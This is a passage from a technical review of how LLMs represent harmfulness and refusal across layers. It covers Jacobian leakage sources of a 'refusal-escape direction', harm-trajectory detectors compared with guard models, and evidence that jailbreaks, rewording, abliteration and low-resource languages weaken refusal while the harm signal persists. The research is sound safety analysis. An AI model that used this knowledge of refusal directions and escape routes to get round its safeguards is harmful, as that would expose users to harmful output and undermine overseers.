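The second term is already orthogonal to Uₜ. For any u in Uₜ, ⟨JₜᵀRₜ₊₁, u⟩ = ⟨Rₜ₊₁, Jₜu⟩, and this is zero because Jₜu lies in Uₜ₊₁ and Rₜ₊₁ is orthogonal to that subspace. The first term has no such guarantee. Let Bₜ be its part outside Uₜ. Then

Rₜ = Bₜ + JₜᵀRₜ₊₁

Bₜ is the leakage source of step t, the part of a harm-aligned sensitivity that leaves the subspace during the pull-back. The recurrence starts from the terminal source R_T, the part of Y outside U_T. Applying it repeatedly gives

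R₀ = B₀ + J₀ᵀB₁ + J₀ᵀJ₁ᵀB₂ + … + J₀ᵀ⋯J_{T−1}ᵀR_T

For example, take a one-step model whose Jacobian J has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). Let U₀ be the line spanned by (1, 0), and let Y = (0.8, 0.6).

1. J sends (1, 0) to (1, 0), so U₁ is the same line as U₀.
2. Y splits into A₁ = (0.8, 0) and the terminal source R₁ = (0, 0.6).
3. Jᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). It sends A₁ to (0.8, 0.4), so the leakage source is B₀ = (0, 0.4).
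4. Jᵀ leaves R₁ unchanged at (0, 0.6).
5. The refusal-escape direction is R₀ = (0, 0.4) + (0, 0.6) = (0, 1.0).

Pulling Y back directly gives (0.8, 1.0). Its component outside U₀ is also (0, 1.0), with 0.4 coming from leakage and 0.6 from the terminal source.

J maps the harm line exactly onto itself. The leakage still arises because the transpose of J sends (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), which turns the line by 26.6 degrees. If Y were exactly (1, 0), the terminal source would be zero, but R₀ would still be (0, 0.5).

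### The contribution of each operator

Chen and colleagues also divide the leakage within each layer. Let A be the harm-aligned part of the sensitivity after the attention block's residual addition. Its leakage has four parts:

1. **Identity branch:** the part of A outside U_X.
2. **Addition:** the part of A outside U_O, pulled back through attention and normalisation.
3. **Attention:** the rest of A, pulled back through attention. The part of the result outside U_P counts as attention's leakage, after a further pull-back through normalisation.
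4. **Normalisation:** what remains, pulled back through normalisation. The part outside U_X is the normalisation's leakage.

The MLP block has the same four parts, and the final normalisation has one. Chen and colleagues pull every part back to the input, add the first two kinds together as the residual-addition contribution, and sum over layers. The refusal-escape direction is then exactly the sum of the contributions from normalisation, attention, the MLPs, residual addition and the terminal source.

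They prove that three of the sources can vanish throughout a region of inputs only under certain conditions. The terminal source vanishes only if Y lies in U_T. For a one-dimensional subspace that still affects the target behaviour, the residual sources vanish only if each branch stretches or shrinks the harm direction without turning it. The normalisation source vanishes only if pulling the harm-aligned part back through the normalisation returns it to the subspace. If a condition fails anywhere in a connected region, the corresponding source is nonzero almost everywhere in that region. The proof assumes all the quantities are real-analytic, because a real-analytic function that is zero on a small open set is zero on the whole region. The proof gives no lower bound on a source's size, so a nonzero source could be too small to matter.

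Individual sources can also be large when the total is zero. This happens in the toy MLP block at (1, 0) when Y = (1, 0), so that refusal depends only on x, the harm coordinate. The subspace after the block is the line through (1, 1), and Y splits into (0.5, 0.5) and a terminal source of (0.5, −0.5). Pulling the terminal source back gives (0, −0.5), which cancels the leakage of (0, 0.5), all of it from the identity branch. The terminal source accounts for half of Y's squared length even though refusal depends only on harm, so a large terminal source is not enough to show that refusal depends on something else.

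Part of the terminal source also arises because the comparison covers all tokens at once, while Y is nonzero only for the last token. A change to the word "lock" alters that word's own final hidden state and usually those of the words after it, so a direction in U_T has entries for all of them. If the last token's entries hold half of that direction's squared length and point exactly along Y, the terminal source still holds half of Y's squared length. If U_T is one-dimensional, it can contain Y only if the harm direction leaves every other token's final hidden state unchanged. Adding a last step that keeps only the last token would avoid this problem, and would change the split between leakage and terminal source but not their total.

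### Where changes land and what the harm reading depends on

Pushing the subspace forward to a later layer gives the directions in which input changes that alter harmfulness move the activations there. These can differ from the directions that determine the model's reading of harm at that layer, which come from the gradient of that reading.

In the worked example, suppose the harm reading is s = x₁, so its gradient at the input is (1, 0). After the step, the coordinates are x₁′ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂′ = x₂. In these coordinates s = x₁′ − 0.5x₂′, so the gradient at layer 1 is (1, −0.5). The pushed subspace is the line through (1, 0), which is 26.6 degrees from that gradient.

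Orthogonality to the subspace identifies harm-preserving changes at the input, where Chen and colleagues define the subspace, but generally not in later layers. This matters for anyone who edits hidden states. For example, the change (0, 0.1) at layer 1 is orthogonal to the pushed subspace but lowers s by 0.05. The harm-preserving input change (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) at layer 1, which preserves s but is not orthogonal to the pushed subspace. R₀ is unaffected because it depends only on the input subspace and the full pull-back.

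If g is the gradient after the step, the gradient before it is Jᵀg, and pushing that forward gives JJᵀg. This is parallel to g exactly when g is an eigenvector of JJᵀ. If J is a rotation, JJᵀ is the identity matrix, so the two directions agree for every g. If J stretches some directions more than others, they usually differ. For example, if J doubles the first coordinate and g = (1, 1), the earlier gradient is (2, 1) and its push-forward is (4, 1), 31 degrees from g. For a one-dimensional subspace and an invertible J, a step leaks exactly when the push-forward and the gradient point in different directions.

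The split between leakage and terminal source also depends on which of the two directions is used. With the layer-1 gradient, Y = (0.8, 0.6) splits into 0.8 × (1, −0.5) and (0, 1.0). Pulling back the first part gives (0.8, 0), with no leakage, and the second part stays at (0, 1.0). The refusal-escape direction is still (0, 1.0), but all of it now comes from the terminal source. Choosing the layer-1 gradient amounts to using a different inner product at layer 1.

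### Measured layer Jacobians

Measurements are needed to tell how far real models depart from the harmless case of pure rotation. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures how unevenly a layer stretches different directions. In Llama it was about a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle ones, and between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve. For a condition number κ, the cosine between a gradient and the pushed direction can be as low as 2κ/(1 + κ²), so at κ = 100 the angle between them can reach 89 degrees in a single layer. This is a worst case. The actual angle could be smaller,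 because the most extreme stretching may affect directions that have little to do with harm.

To measure how much each layer rotates its input, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that the layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions they become. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and about 0.016 for random subspaces. It rose in Llama from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end. They describe the early layers as nearly pure rotators, but a pure rotation has a condition number of 1. These layers have much higher condition numbers, so they must also stretch some directions far more than others.

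They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each describing a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random real 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are also complex.

The late layers look nearly symmetric mainly because of the residual connection. After Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity matrix from each Jacobian, the overlap stayed below about 0.2 at every depth. The late blocks still rotate directions, but their contribution is smaller relative to the identity, so more of the harm subspace should pass through unchanged.

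In the worked example, the entry 0.5 in J causes all the leakage. Without it, J would be the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how much of each Jacobian consists of such off-diagonal structure, after a change of basis that puts the eigenvalues on the diagonal. On their scale from 0 to 1, the example scores 0.33, while Llama's layers fell from 0.91 to 0.47 with depth. Leakage is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the example, although these measurements did not involve harm directions.

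Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians together and found a strong bottleneck. They measured it with an entropy-based effective rank, which equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The effective rank of the whole network was 6.7 in Llama, 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo. OLMo's was about 326 before training, so training created most of the bottleneck. When they removed the off-diagonal structure from every layer of Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

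This bottleneck complicates any comparison at the final layer. If only about seven output directions remain, two unrelated input directions will typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.4 after the push-forward, compared with 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. An overlap between the propagated harm subspace and the target-behaviour direction therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap for random directions pushed through the same layers.

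Fernando and Guitchounts computed these Jacobians by passing each last-token vector through a layer on its own, with no other tokens to attend to. This seriously limits the Jacobians' use for studying harm, because they don't capture how attention carries a change in a harmful word to the end of the prompt.

Consistent with the general picture, *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) measured single operators in a trained language model and found that attention and the MLPs expand small changes, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the expansion. By the formula above, ignoring the gains, normalisation shrinks a non-radial change only when ρ is greater than 1. For token vectors with small entries, it enlarges the change.

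*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* includes the effects on later tokens and measures growth across layers as an exponent, the natural logarithm of the stretching factor divided by the number of layers. A change that doubles in length over 16 layers has an exponent of 0.043. How strongly a direction survives in an average Jacobian depends on how much it grows, how consistent its effect is across later tokens, and how consistent that effect is across prompts. In the four models tested, the singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

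In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters and found a much more orderly pattern. From one layer to the next, the directions for a set of concepts rotated together by about 29 degrees. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary hidden states and not to the concepts, explained 93% of the variation in their new positions, while assuming no movement explained 76%. If harm directions moved in this way, the push-forward and the gradient would nearly agree.

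The two results don't necessarily conflict. Oskin fitted the rotation to hidden states that the model reaches on real text, while a Jacobian also covers directions that no text produces. Those directions may account for much of the extreme stretching. But Oskin's models were small and had no safety training, so the harm subspace in a large chat model may not move rigidly.

Oskin also found that the last layers write the predicted word into the residual stream as mostly new content. A rotation explained only 38% of the change between layers 8 and 11. In the paired sum, the copied part u may carry information about harm without favouring any output word, and J_F u contains what the later MLPs add in response to it. If this also holds for refusal, a harm direction from a middle layer need not resemble the final-layer direction it influences.

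### Finite changes

All these rules describe infinitesimal changes, but rewording a prompt makes a finite change. For RMSNorm at z = (3, 4), adding (−4, 3) gives a linear estimate of (−0.28, 1.98) for the output, which has length 2. The true output is (−0.2, 1.4), because RMSNorm always gives a two-dimensional vector a length of 1.41. The estimate has the right direction but is 41% too long. In the toy MLP, the derivative at (−0.1, 0) is zero, so the linear estimate is no change, but adding 0.5 to x takes the input past the threshold and raises the second output from 0 to 0.4.

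Recomputing the Jacobian along the path from one input to the other removes the error. Chen and colleagues connect a refused prompt and its reworded version by a straight line between their embeddings. Adding up the first-order changes over infinitely many small steps along this line gives the exact difference along Y between the two final hidden states, but each step needs its own Jacobian.

Padding creates an extreme case because Chen and colleagues add rows of zeros to the original prompt where the reworded prompt has extra tokens. At a row of zeros, ρ is √ε. With a typical ε of 10⁻⁵, the first normalisation multiplies a tiny change by about 316 before applying the gains. For larger changes, this linear estimate is too high. If the entries of the row rise to a root mean square of 0.01, it gives an output root mean square of 3.2, but the true value is 0.95. Some of the sensitivity that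 Chen and colleagues find at padded prompts may therefore come from the normalisation rather than from what the model learned about harm or refusal.

Oskin's measurements are direct evidence that derivatives describe larger differences poorly. For each layer, Oskin compared the average Jacobian of the layer's update with the matrix that best predicts this update from real hidden states. The two matrices would be equal if the hidden states were Gaussian. Their cosine similarity was only 0.44 on the real states, compared with 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance. A harm direction computed from differences between prompts may therefore move through the layers differently from one computed from derivatives, even if the two start out the same.

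The linear approximation is even less reliable for a complete reply. Jaca and colleagues added small random changes to a prompt's embeddings and tracked the newest token's hidden state as the model wrote. The hidden states' paths separated in sudden jumps, probably because a small change has little effect until it makes the model choose a different word. Derivatives at the end of the prompt can describe the scores for the first token of a reply, but a reply that starts as a refusal can still turn into an answer a few words later.

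## What measurements show across the layers

Most studies that track harm through a model's layers measure each layer separately, usually by fitting a new direction or probe there, and then compare the results. These comparisons show where in the model the representations of harmful and harmless prompts diverge. Because the studies don't propagate anything from one layer to the next, they don't show whether one subspace carries the difference through the layers.

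### Harm trajectories

The most detailed of these studies is the one by Mohammad and Bayazıt. At each layer l they fit a direction v_l by LDA with shrinkage, then compute its cosine similarity with the last token's hidden state:

p_l = ⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / (|h_l| |v_l|)

The values from the first layer to the last form the prompt's harm trajectory. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the values for harmful prompts stay near zero until about layer 8, rise through the middle layers and end at about 0.4 or more. At 0.4, the component along the harm direction accounts for 16% of the hidden state's squared length. The values for harmless prompts stay flat or oscillate around zero. Mohammad and Bayazıt saw the same pattern in Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

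They summarise each trajectory with seven numbers:

1. The final value.
2. The mean over all layers.
3. The total rise, from the first value to the last.
4. The curvature, which is the average size of p_{l+1} − 2p_l + p_{l−1}.
5. The monotonicity, which is the share of steps on which the value rises.
6. The onset layer, where the value first exceeds a threshold set at the 90th percentile of the training trajectories.
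7. The value at the onset layer.

For example, the trajectory 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 has a final value of 0.4, a mean of 0.2, a total rise of 0.4, a curvature of 0.23 and a monotonicity of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.25, the onset layer is the third, where the value is 0.3.

The onset layer and monotonicity differ a lot between kinds of harm:

| Kind of prompt | Onset, Llama | Onset, OLMo 2 | Monotonicity, Llama | Monotonicity, OLMo 2 |
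|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 7.4 | 5.9 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 13.1 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Harmless | – | – | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The harmful trajectories rise monotonically, as Mohammad and Bayazıt describe them, only when averaged over many prompts, and only from layer 8 onwards. Llama has 31 steps between layers, and even the trajectory of a single jailbreak prompt typically fails to rise on about five of them. For a prompt with a social stereotype, the number is about 13.

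Their explanation for the jailbreak prompts is that the harmful intent is hidden at first and revealed gradually. But attention gives the last token access to the whole prompt from the first layer on, so intent revealed late in the prompt need not appear in late layers. Gradual disclosure should also delay the onset, yet jailbreak prompts have the earliest onset, about seven layers before direct requests. These prompts may instead have a recognisable style, such as long role-play instructions, that early layers can detect. The early part of their trajectories would then measure style more than harm.

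A single threshold for all layers is hard to reconcile with jailbreak prompts crossing it around layer 7, where harmful prompts are supposed to be near zero. Either the threshold varies by layer or jailbreak prompts don't follow the general pattern.

### The HERALD detector

HERALD is Mohammad and Bayazıt's name for the detector that classifies prompts from these seven numbers. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. They compared it on eight test sets with four guard models, which are separate language models trained to flag harmful text. The two strongest were Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 2. The F1 scores were:

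| Test set | HERALD on OLMo 2 | HERALD on Llama | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 98.4 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| XSTest | 95.8 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 84.1 |
| HarmBench | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 78.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Aegis | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.9 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 82.9 |
| ToxicChat | 74.6 | 64.9 | 78.9 | 71.8 |
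| OpenAI Moderation | 73.1 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 76.1 |
| Average | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 84.4 |

HERALD had the best average on OLMo 2, but on the other three models it averaged 84.7 to 86.3, below Llama Guard 3. Mohammad and Bayazıt's scores show it beating every guard model on WildJailbreak only when it runs on OLMo 2, though they write that it does so whichever model it runs on.

WildJailbreak also shares a source with the training data. On the 412 prompts that differed most from the training data, HERALD's lead on OLMo 2 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9, and on Llama, HERALD trailed Llama Guard 3 by 1.7 points.

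The largest losses were on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, where HERALD on OLMo 2 scored 4.3 and 8.4 points below Llama Guard 3. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that these sets contain more implicit harms, which depend on context and don't produce a steady rise. They also suggest that the training data may not cover the style of these sets. They propose using several directions per layer for implicit harms.

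### Shape against final value

Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the shape of a trajectory matters, not just its final value. Using only the final value lowered the average F1 score by 1.5 to 1.9 points on the three models they tested. Part of this loss comes from the choice of layer, because the best single layer was only 0.8 to 1.3 points below the full detector. For OLMo 2 they also report a gap of 1.8 points, but that figure compares an average over seven test sets with one over eight. On the same seven sets, the gap averages 1.0 points and ranges from 0.2 on SimpleSafetyTests to 1.9 on WildJailbreak.

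Giving a small network all the layer values instead of the seven summary numbers improved on the final value by only 0.5 to 0.6 points. The summaries are computed from those same values, so they must work better because a small network learns from them more easily.

The results for the onset layer are inconsistent. Adding it to the other features raised the Llama score from 86.1 to 86.3, but removing it from the full set lowered the score to 85.4. Both comparisons leave out nearly the same information, so the two reduced detectors should score about the same, yet they differ by 0.7 points, as much as many of the gains that Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute to individual features. The shape probably helps a little, but a single well-chosen layer contains most of what the detector uses.

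### What a rising curve shows

Mohammad and Bayazıt also offer a proposition to explain the rise. They assume, among other things, that the average projection of harmful prompts increases with depth, and conclude that the average trajectory of these prompts increases. A reviewer objected that this nearly restates the observation. Mohammad and Bayazıt replied that they meant it as a conditional statement with empirical assumptions, and added a more formal version.

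The formal version assumes that the Fisher ratio, which LDA maximises, never falls from one layer to the next. This ratio is the squared gap between the class means divided by the within-class variance, so it can rise even when the projection doesn't. If the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3 and the variance from 0.04 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 4 to 9.

LDA also doesn't put harmless prompts at zero, because it determines a direction but no origin. Suppose the average hidden state is (3, 1) for harmless prompts and (3, 2) for harmful ones, and the harm direction is (0, 1). The averages have cosine similarities of 0.32 and 0.55 with that direction. The proposition therefore doesn't explain the flat harmless trajectories, which are an empirical finding.

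A more important limitation is that each layer has its own fitted direction. A rising curve then shows that harmful prompts align better with whatever direction separates the classes at that layer. Two toy cases show why this says little about a subspace carried forward:

- A layer erases the old harm signal and writes a stronger one at right angles to it, using information from other tokens. The curve rises, but nothing along the old direction survives.
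- A layer rotates every hidden state by 30 degrees. The fitted direction rotates with them and the curve stays flat, although the layer carries the signal forward perfectly.

Directions estimated from different training samples are highly similar, but this comparison is between directions at the same layer, so it doesn't show whether the direction stays the same across layers. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found that separability also grows across layers for six scientific topics in 11 models, so this growth is not specific to harm. Separability was also stronger when the prompt called for structured reasoning, even when the surface content was the same.

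Mohammad and Bayazıt took 200 WildJailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse and ablated the harm direction at one layer at a time. At the layer with the steepest rise, typically between 14 and 18, this cut Llama's refusals from 94.5% to 61.0%. At layer 4 it cut them only to 89.0%, and at layer 30 to 88.0%. The weak effect at layer 4 is some indirect evidence that the harm signal in the middle layers isn't simply carried forward from the direction found at layer 4. However, they report no comparison with random directions, so some of the drop may come from disturbing the hidden state at a sensitive layer.

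### Testing whether a direction is carried forward

A direct test would map a harm direction from one layer to an adjacent layer and compare it with the direction fitted there. The correct mapping depends on the kind of direction. A mean difference is a displacement between hidden states, so the Jacobian J maps it forward to the next layer. An LDA direction is a set of weights for scoring hidden states, so Jᵀ maps it back to the previous layer.

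For example, suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Before the layer, the mean difference is (1, 1) and both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each class, so the LDA direction is also (1, 1). After the layer, the mean difference is (2, 1), which is the push-forward of the old one. The variances are now 4 and 1, so the new LDA direction is (0.5, 1). Pushing the old LDA direction forward gives (2, 1), which is 37 degrees from the new one even though the layer has lost no information. Pulling the new LDA direction back gives (1, 1), the same as the old one.

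In a real model, the Jacobian would have to cover all tokens and would vary by prompt. The part of the next layer's mean difference that the push-forward doesn't explain would estimate the linear approximation's error. Over many layers, the test would also need random directions as a baseline, because of the bottleneck that Fernando and Guitchounts found. Mohammad and Bayazıt report no such comparison between layers.

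### Concept Allocation Zones

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) compares directions between layers, though without Jacobians and for concepts other than harm. It covers seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry used 250 contrasting pairs of texts and measured separation at each layer as the distance between the two class averages divided by the overall spread within the classes.

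Plotting separation against depth often gives a curve with several peaks. A Concept Allocation Zone is the stretch of layers around one peak, bounded by the low points on either side. Together, the zones cover the whole model, and there are 2.20 on average per concept in each model. This number depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Henry's detector accepts peaks that stand out by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum. Raising this threshold to 10% reduces the total number of zones for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL from ten to seven.

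Where a concept had two peaks, the mean differences at the shallow and deep peaks had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. This could mean that the model represents the concept in two ways, or that one direction turns gradually. A turn of 5 degrees per layer gives a similarity of 0.996 between adjacent layers but only 0.26 between layers 15 apart. Henry considers the question open. If harm behaved similarly, a direction from an early layer would be a poor substitute for one from a later layer, even if the signal were continuous.

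The second version of the paper, from August 2026, withdraws or corrects many claims of the first, published in May. Henry had reported that concepts peak in a fairly consistent order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. The new analysis gives 0.05, or 0.43 if each concept's depth is read at its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring one. Henry also withdrew the claim that the direction changes abruptly between peaks. None of the seven predictions Henry fixed in advance now counts as confirmed.

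Such profiles can be fragile. In one correction, Henry rebuilt the dataset, and the main peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL moved from layer 29 of 48 to layer 45. A peak also doesn't show where a model uses a concept. In a pilot test of the models' next-word predictions, ablation at the peaks had no more effect than ablation at matched control layers.

Moral valence is the closest of the seven concepts to harmfulness, but human raters checked ten of its pairs and found no clean example. The pairs contrasted opposite moral judgements rather than texts with and without a moral judgement. In a companion study of 17 concepts, exfiltration, a safety concept, was the deepest on average, at 81% of the models' depth.

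### Why the profiles differ

In published measurements, the signal for harm or safety peaks anywhere from a quarter of the way through a model to its last layers. The studies often disagree because they contrast different things. Zhou and colleagues, who separated harmful from harmless prompts, reached 95% accuracy after the first few layers. For *NeuroBreak*, a visual tool for analysing jailbreaks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer on 3,600 prompts and tested it on 400. Accuracy rose more slowly, from as low as 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. Their prompts came from a collection of reworded and extended harmful requests, so the probes may have partly learned to predict which of these the model would answer.

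In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B thousands of ethically doubtful questions about technology in eight languages. They labeled each question by whether other language models judged the reply harmful. At every layer, they looked for sparse-autoencoder features at the last token of the prompt that predicted this label. They measured prediction by mutual information, which is zero if the feature and the label are independent.

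The scores were near zero in the first third of the layers, and nearly all the peaks were in the last third. In Llama, features that predicted harmful replies peaked at layer 19 for English and between layers 26 and 31 for the other languages. These late peaks show where the reply becomes predictable, and the models may recognise harm earlier. For example, if a model represented every question as equally harmful from the fifth layer on, that information couldn't predict which questions it would answer.

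In Llama and Qwen, the directions of these late features also overlapped with those of features that identify the prompt's language, most strongly in the late layers. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar ablated five harm features while the models answered Hindi prompts, all three models gave fewer harmful replies, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi. Gemma, whose overlap was 0.04 compared with more than 0.5 for the other two, kept replying in Hindi. A late-layer subspace that predicts harmful replies may therefore include directions the model uses to choose its output language.

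The choice of measure also affects the profile across layers. Accuracy has a ceiling, so it can barely change even when the classes move much further apart. With Gaussian classes, increasing the gap between the averages from 4 to 8 standard deviations raises accuracy only from 97.7% to 99.997%. Henry's separation measure has no ceiling, but it doesn't account for the direction of the spread. Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 0) and the variances within each class are 0.1 along the first axis and 3.9 along the second. The separation is 0.5, and the best linear rule is right 94% of the time. Swapping the variances leaves the separation at 0.5 but lowers the best rule's accuracy to 60%.

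Normalisation matters because the length of hidden states changes with depth. If the raw projection onto the harm direction stays at 2 while the rest of the hidden state grows from length 2 to length 6, the cosine similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.32. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's ablation, using raw projections lowered the detector's score by 1.8 to 2.3 points.

A curve measured at the last token has to start low if every prompt ends with the same chat-format token. The early rise may then show attention moving information to the end of the prompt, even if the hidden states of the harmful words already differ. The results also depend on which late token is measured. Henry cites Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is clearest at the last token of the instruction, and refusal at the last token of the chat format that follows it.

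Other profiles measure a layer's influence on the reply instead of the information it contains. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) scaled each layer's attention and MLP weights down and up by 20% and counted refusals of 2,000 harmful prompts in each of 18 languages. The difference between the two counts is the layer's sensitivity. The layer with the highest total sensitivity across languages was layer 8 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 42 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, so its relative depth varied between models. In Llama, Japanese and Korean had additional peaks at layers 12 to 14, and Dutch at layers 18, 19 and 29. The measure can miss important layers, because a layer scores zero if both changes reduce refusals equally.

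Mohammad and Bayazıt's trajectories also start to rise at about layer 8. This may be a coincidence, since a layer can affect refusal without making harm easier to read from its output.

Different layers may represent different aspects of harm. Li and colleagues examined sparse-autoencoder features that harmful prompts activated at four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 3, the features mostly represented words and local meaning, such as lying and spying. Layer 7 had features for concrete scenarios such as crimes and weapons, layer 11 for fraud and hiding evidence, and layer 15 for broad categories such as illegal activity and abuse. Drug-related prompts already activated the features strongly at layer 7, while malware prompts stood out at layer 15. These are selected examples from the first half of the model, and each layer has its own autoencoder, so activation strengths aren't strictly comparable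 between layers. If the pattern is real, no single layer is best for finding all kinds of harm, and a profile averaged over them depends on the mix of prompts.

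## How the final-layer subspace relates to refusal

The terminal source is the part of the target-behaviour direction that lies outside the final-layer harmful-semantics subspace. Chen and colleagues interpret it as the part of a model's choice between answering and refusing that its recognition of harm can't explain. Such a part can exist only if recognising harm and refusing are separate in the model. There is good evidence that they are, but it is much less clear that the terminal source measures this separation.

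### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the chat-format tokens after the instruction were missing. They therefore compared the hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the chat format.

Harm and refusal coincide on prompts that a model handles correctly, so Zhao and colleagues studied its mistakes, which were harmful instructions it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. They checked whether the representation of each mistake was closer to those of refused harmful instructions or accepted harmless ones. The mistakes grouped by harm at the instruction's last token and by refusal at the chat format's last token. Of the positions tested near the end of the prompt, the instruction's last token was the only one where the mistakes grouped by harm in every model. In Llama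 2, the harm direction from the instruction's last token and the refusal direction from the chat format's last token had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the grouping at the later token. The model may have misjudged the instructions it handled wrongly, in which case the later token could still represent harm as the model sees it. Their test with the appended question about harm is evidence against this, particularly the half of it that used harmful instructions:

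| Instruction | Usual answer | After steering with the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

With harmless instructions, the refusal direction left the answer at "No", as a direction with no effect would. With harmful ones, it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that made the instruction look more harmful would have left it at "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to favour negative replies whatever the question is.

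A model can also lose its tendency to refuse while keeping its representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harm signal. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* tested 12 models, including base models and "abliterated" ones, whose refusal direction had been removed. On average across the 12, a random harmful prompt scored higher along a fitted direction than a random harmless one 98% of the time.

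For reworded prompts that models answered, the refusal signal was generally low, but the harm signal stayed high for only some kinds of rewording. Even so, a detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasively worded harmful prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Translation provides another test, because models often answer a harmful request in Swahili or Khmer that they would refuse in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each of 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in the ten languages with the most web text, 78.9% in seven intermediate ones and 43.9% in the six with the least. In those last six, they refused only 9.8%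 of the harmless prompts, so their refusals still depended on whether a prompt was harmful.

The study computed a mean difference from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one over 85% of the time. However, harmful prompts scored lower than in the high-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. If harmful and harmless prompts score 8 and 2 in English and 4 and 0 in Khmer, the score separates them perfectly in both languages, but the model refuses only the harmful English prompts.

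These ranking figures cover all the harmful prompts, so the refused ones could account for much of the separation, but they can't account for all of it. For example, if a model refuses 30% of the harmful prompts and every one of these outranks every harmless prompt, the unrefused harmful prompts must still outrank harmless prompts 79% of the time to give an overall figure of 85%.

Whether the direction represents harm is less certain. The study took it from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found a representation of refusal, and chose the layer at which ablating it most reduced refusals. The direction may therefore represent refusal instead, and the lower scores may just reflect a refusal signal too weak to make the model refuse. Even then, the model must distinguish harmful from harmless prompts somewhere, unless the signal comes from differences in style between the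 two sets of prompts.

The study also built a subspace by computing one unit-length mean difference for each of the ten high-resource languages, stacking them and keeping the top ten singular directions. The rank of 10 does not measure how many dimensions harmfulness occupies, because ten vectors span at most ten dimensions and the study kept them all. A logistic classifier then used a prompt's ten coordinates in the subspace to decide how to steer the model. If the classifier labelled the prompt harmful, the method added the pooled mean difference, and otherwise it ablated that direction.

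With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, the method raised refusals of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts from 9.8% to 12.7%. Without those examples, Llama did worse than with no steering, as the gap between its two refusal rates fell from 26.6 to 19.0 points. With the examples, the gap rose to 41.5 points.

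The harmful prompts that the models still answered show where the method failed:

| Model | Classified as harmless | Classified as harmful and steered, but still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen | 32.2% | 67.8% |

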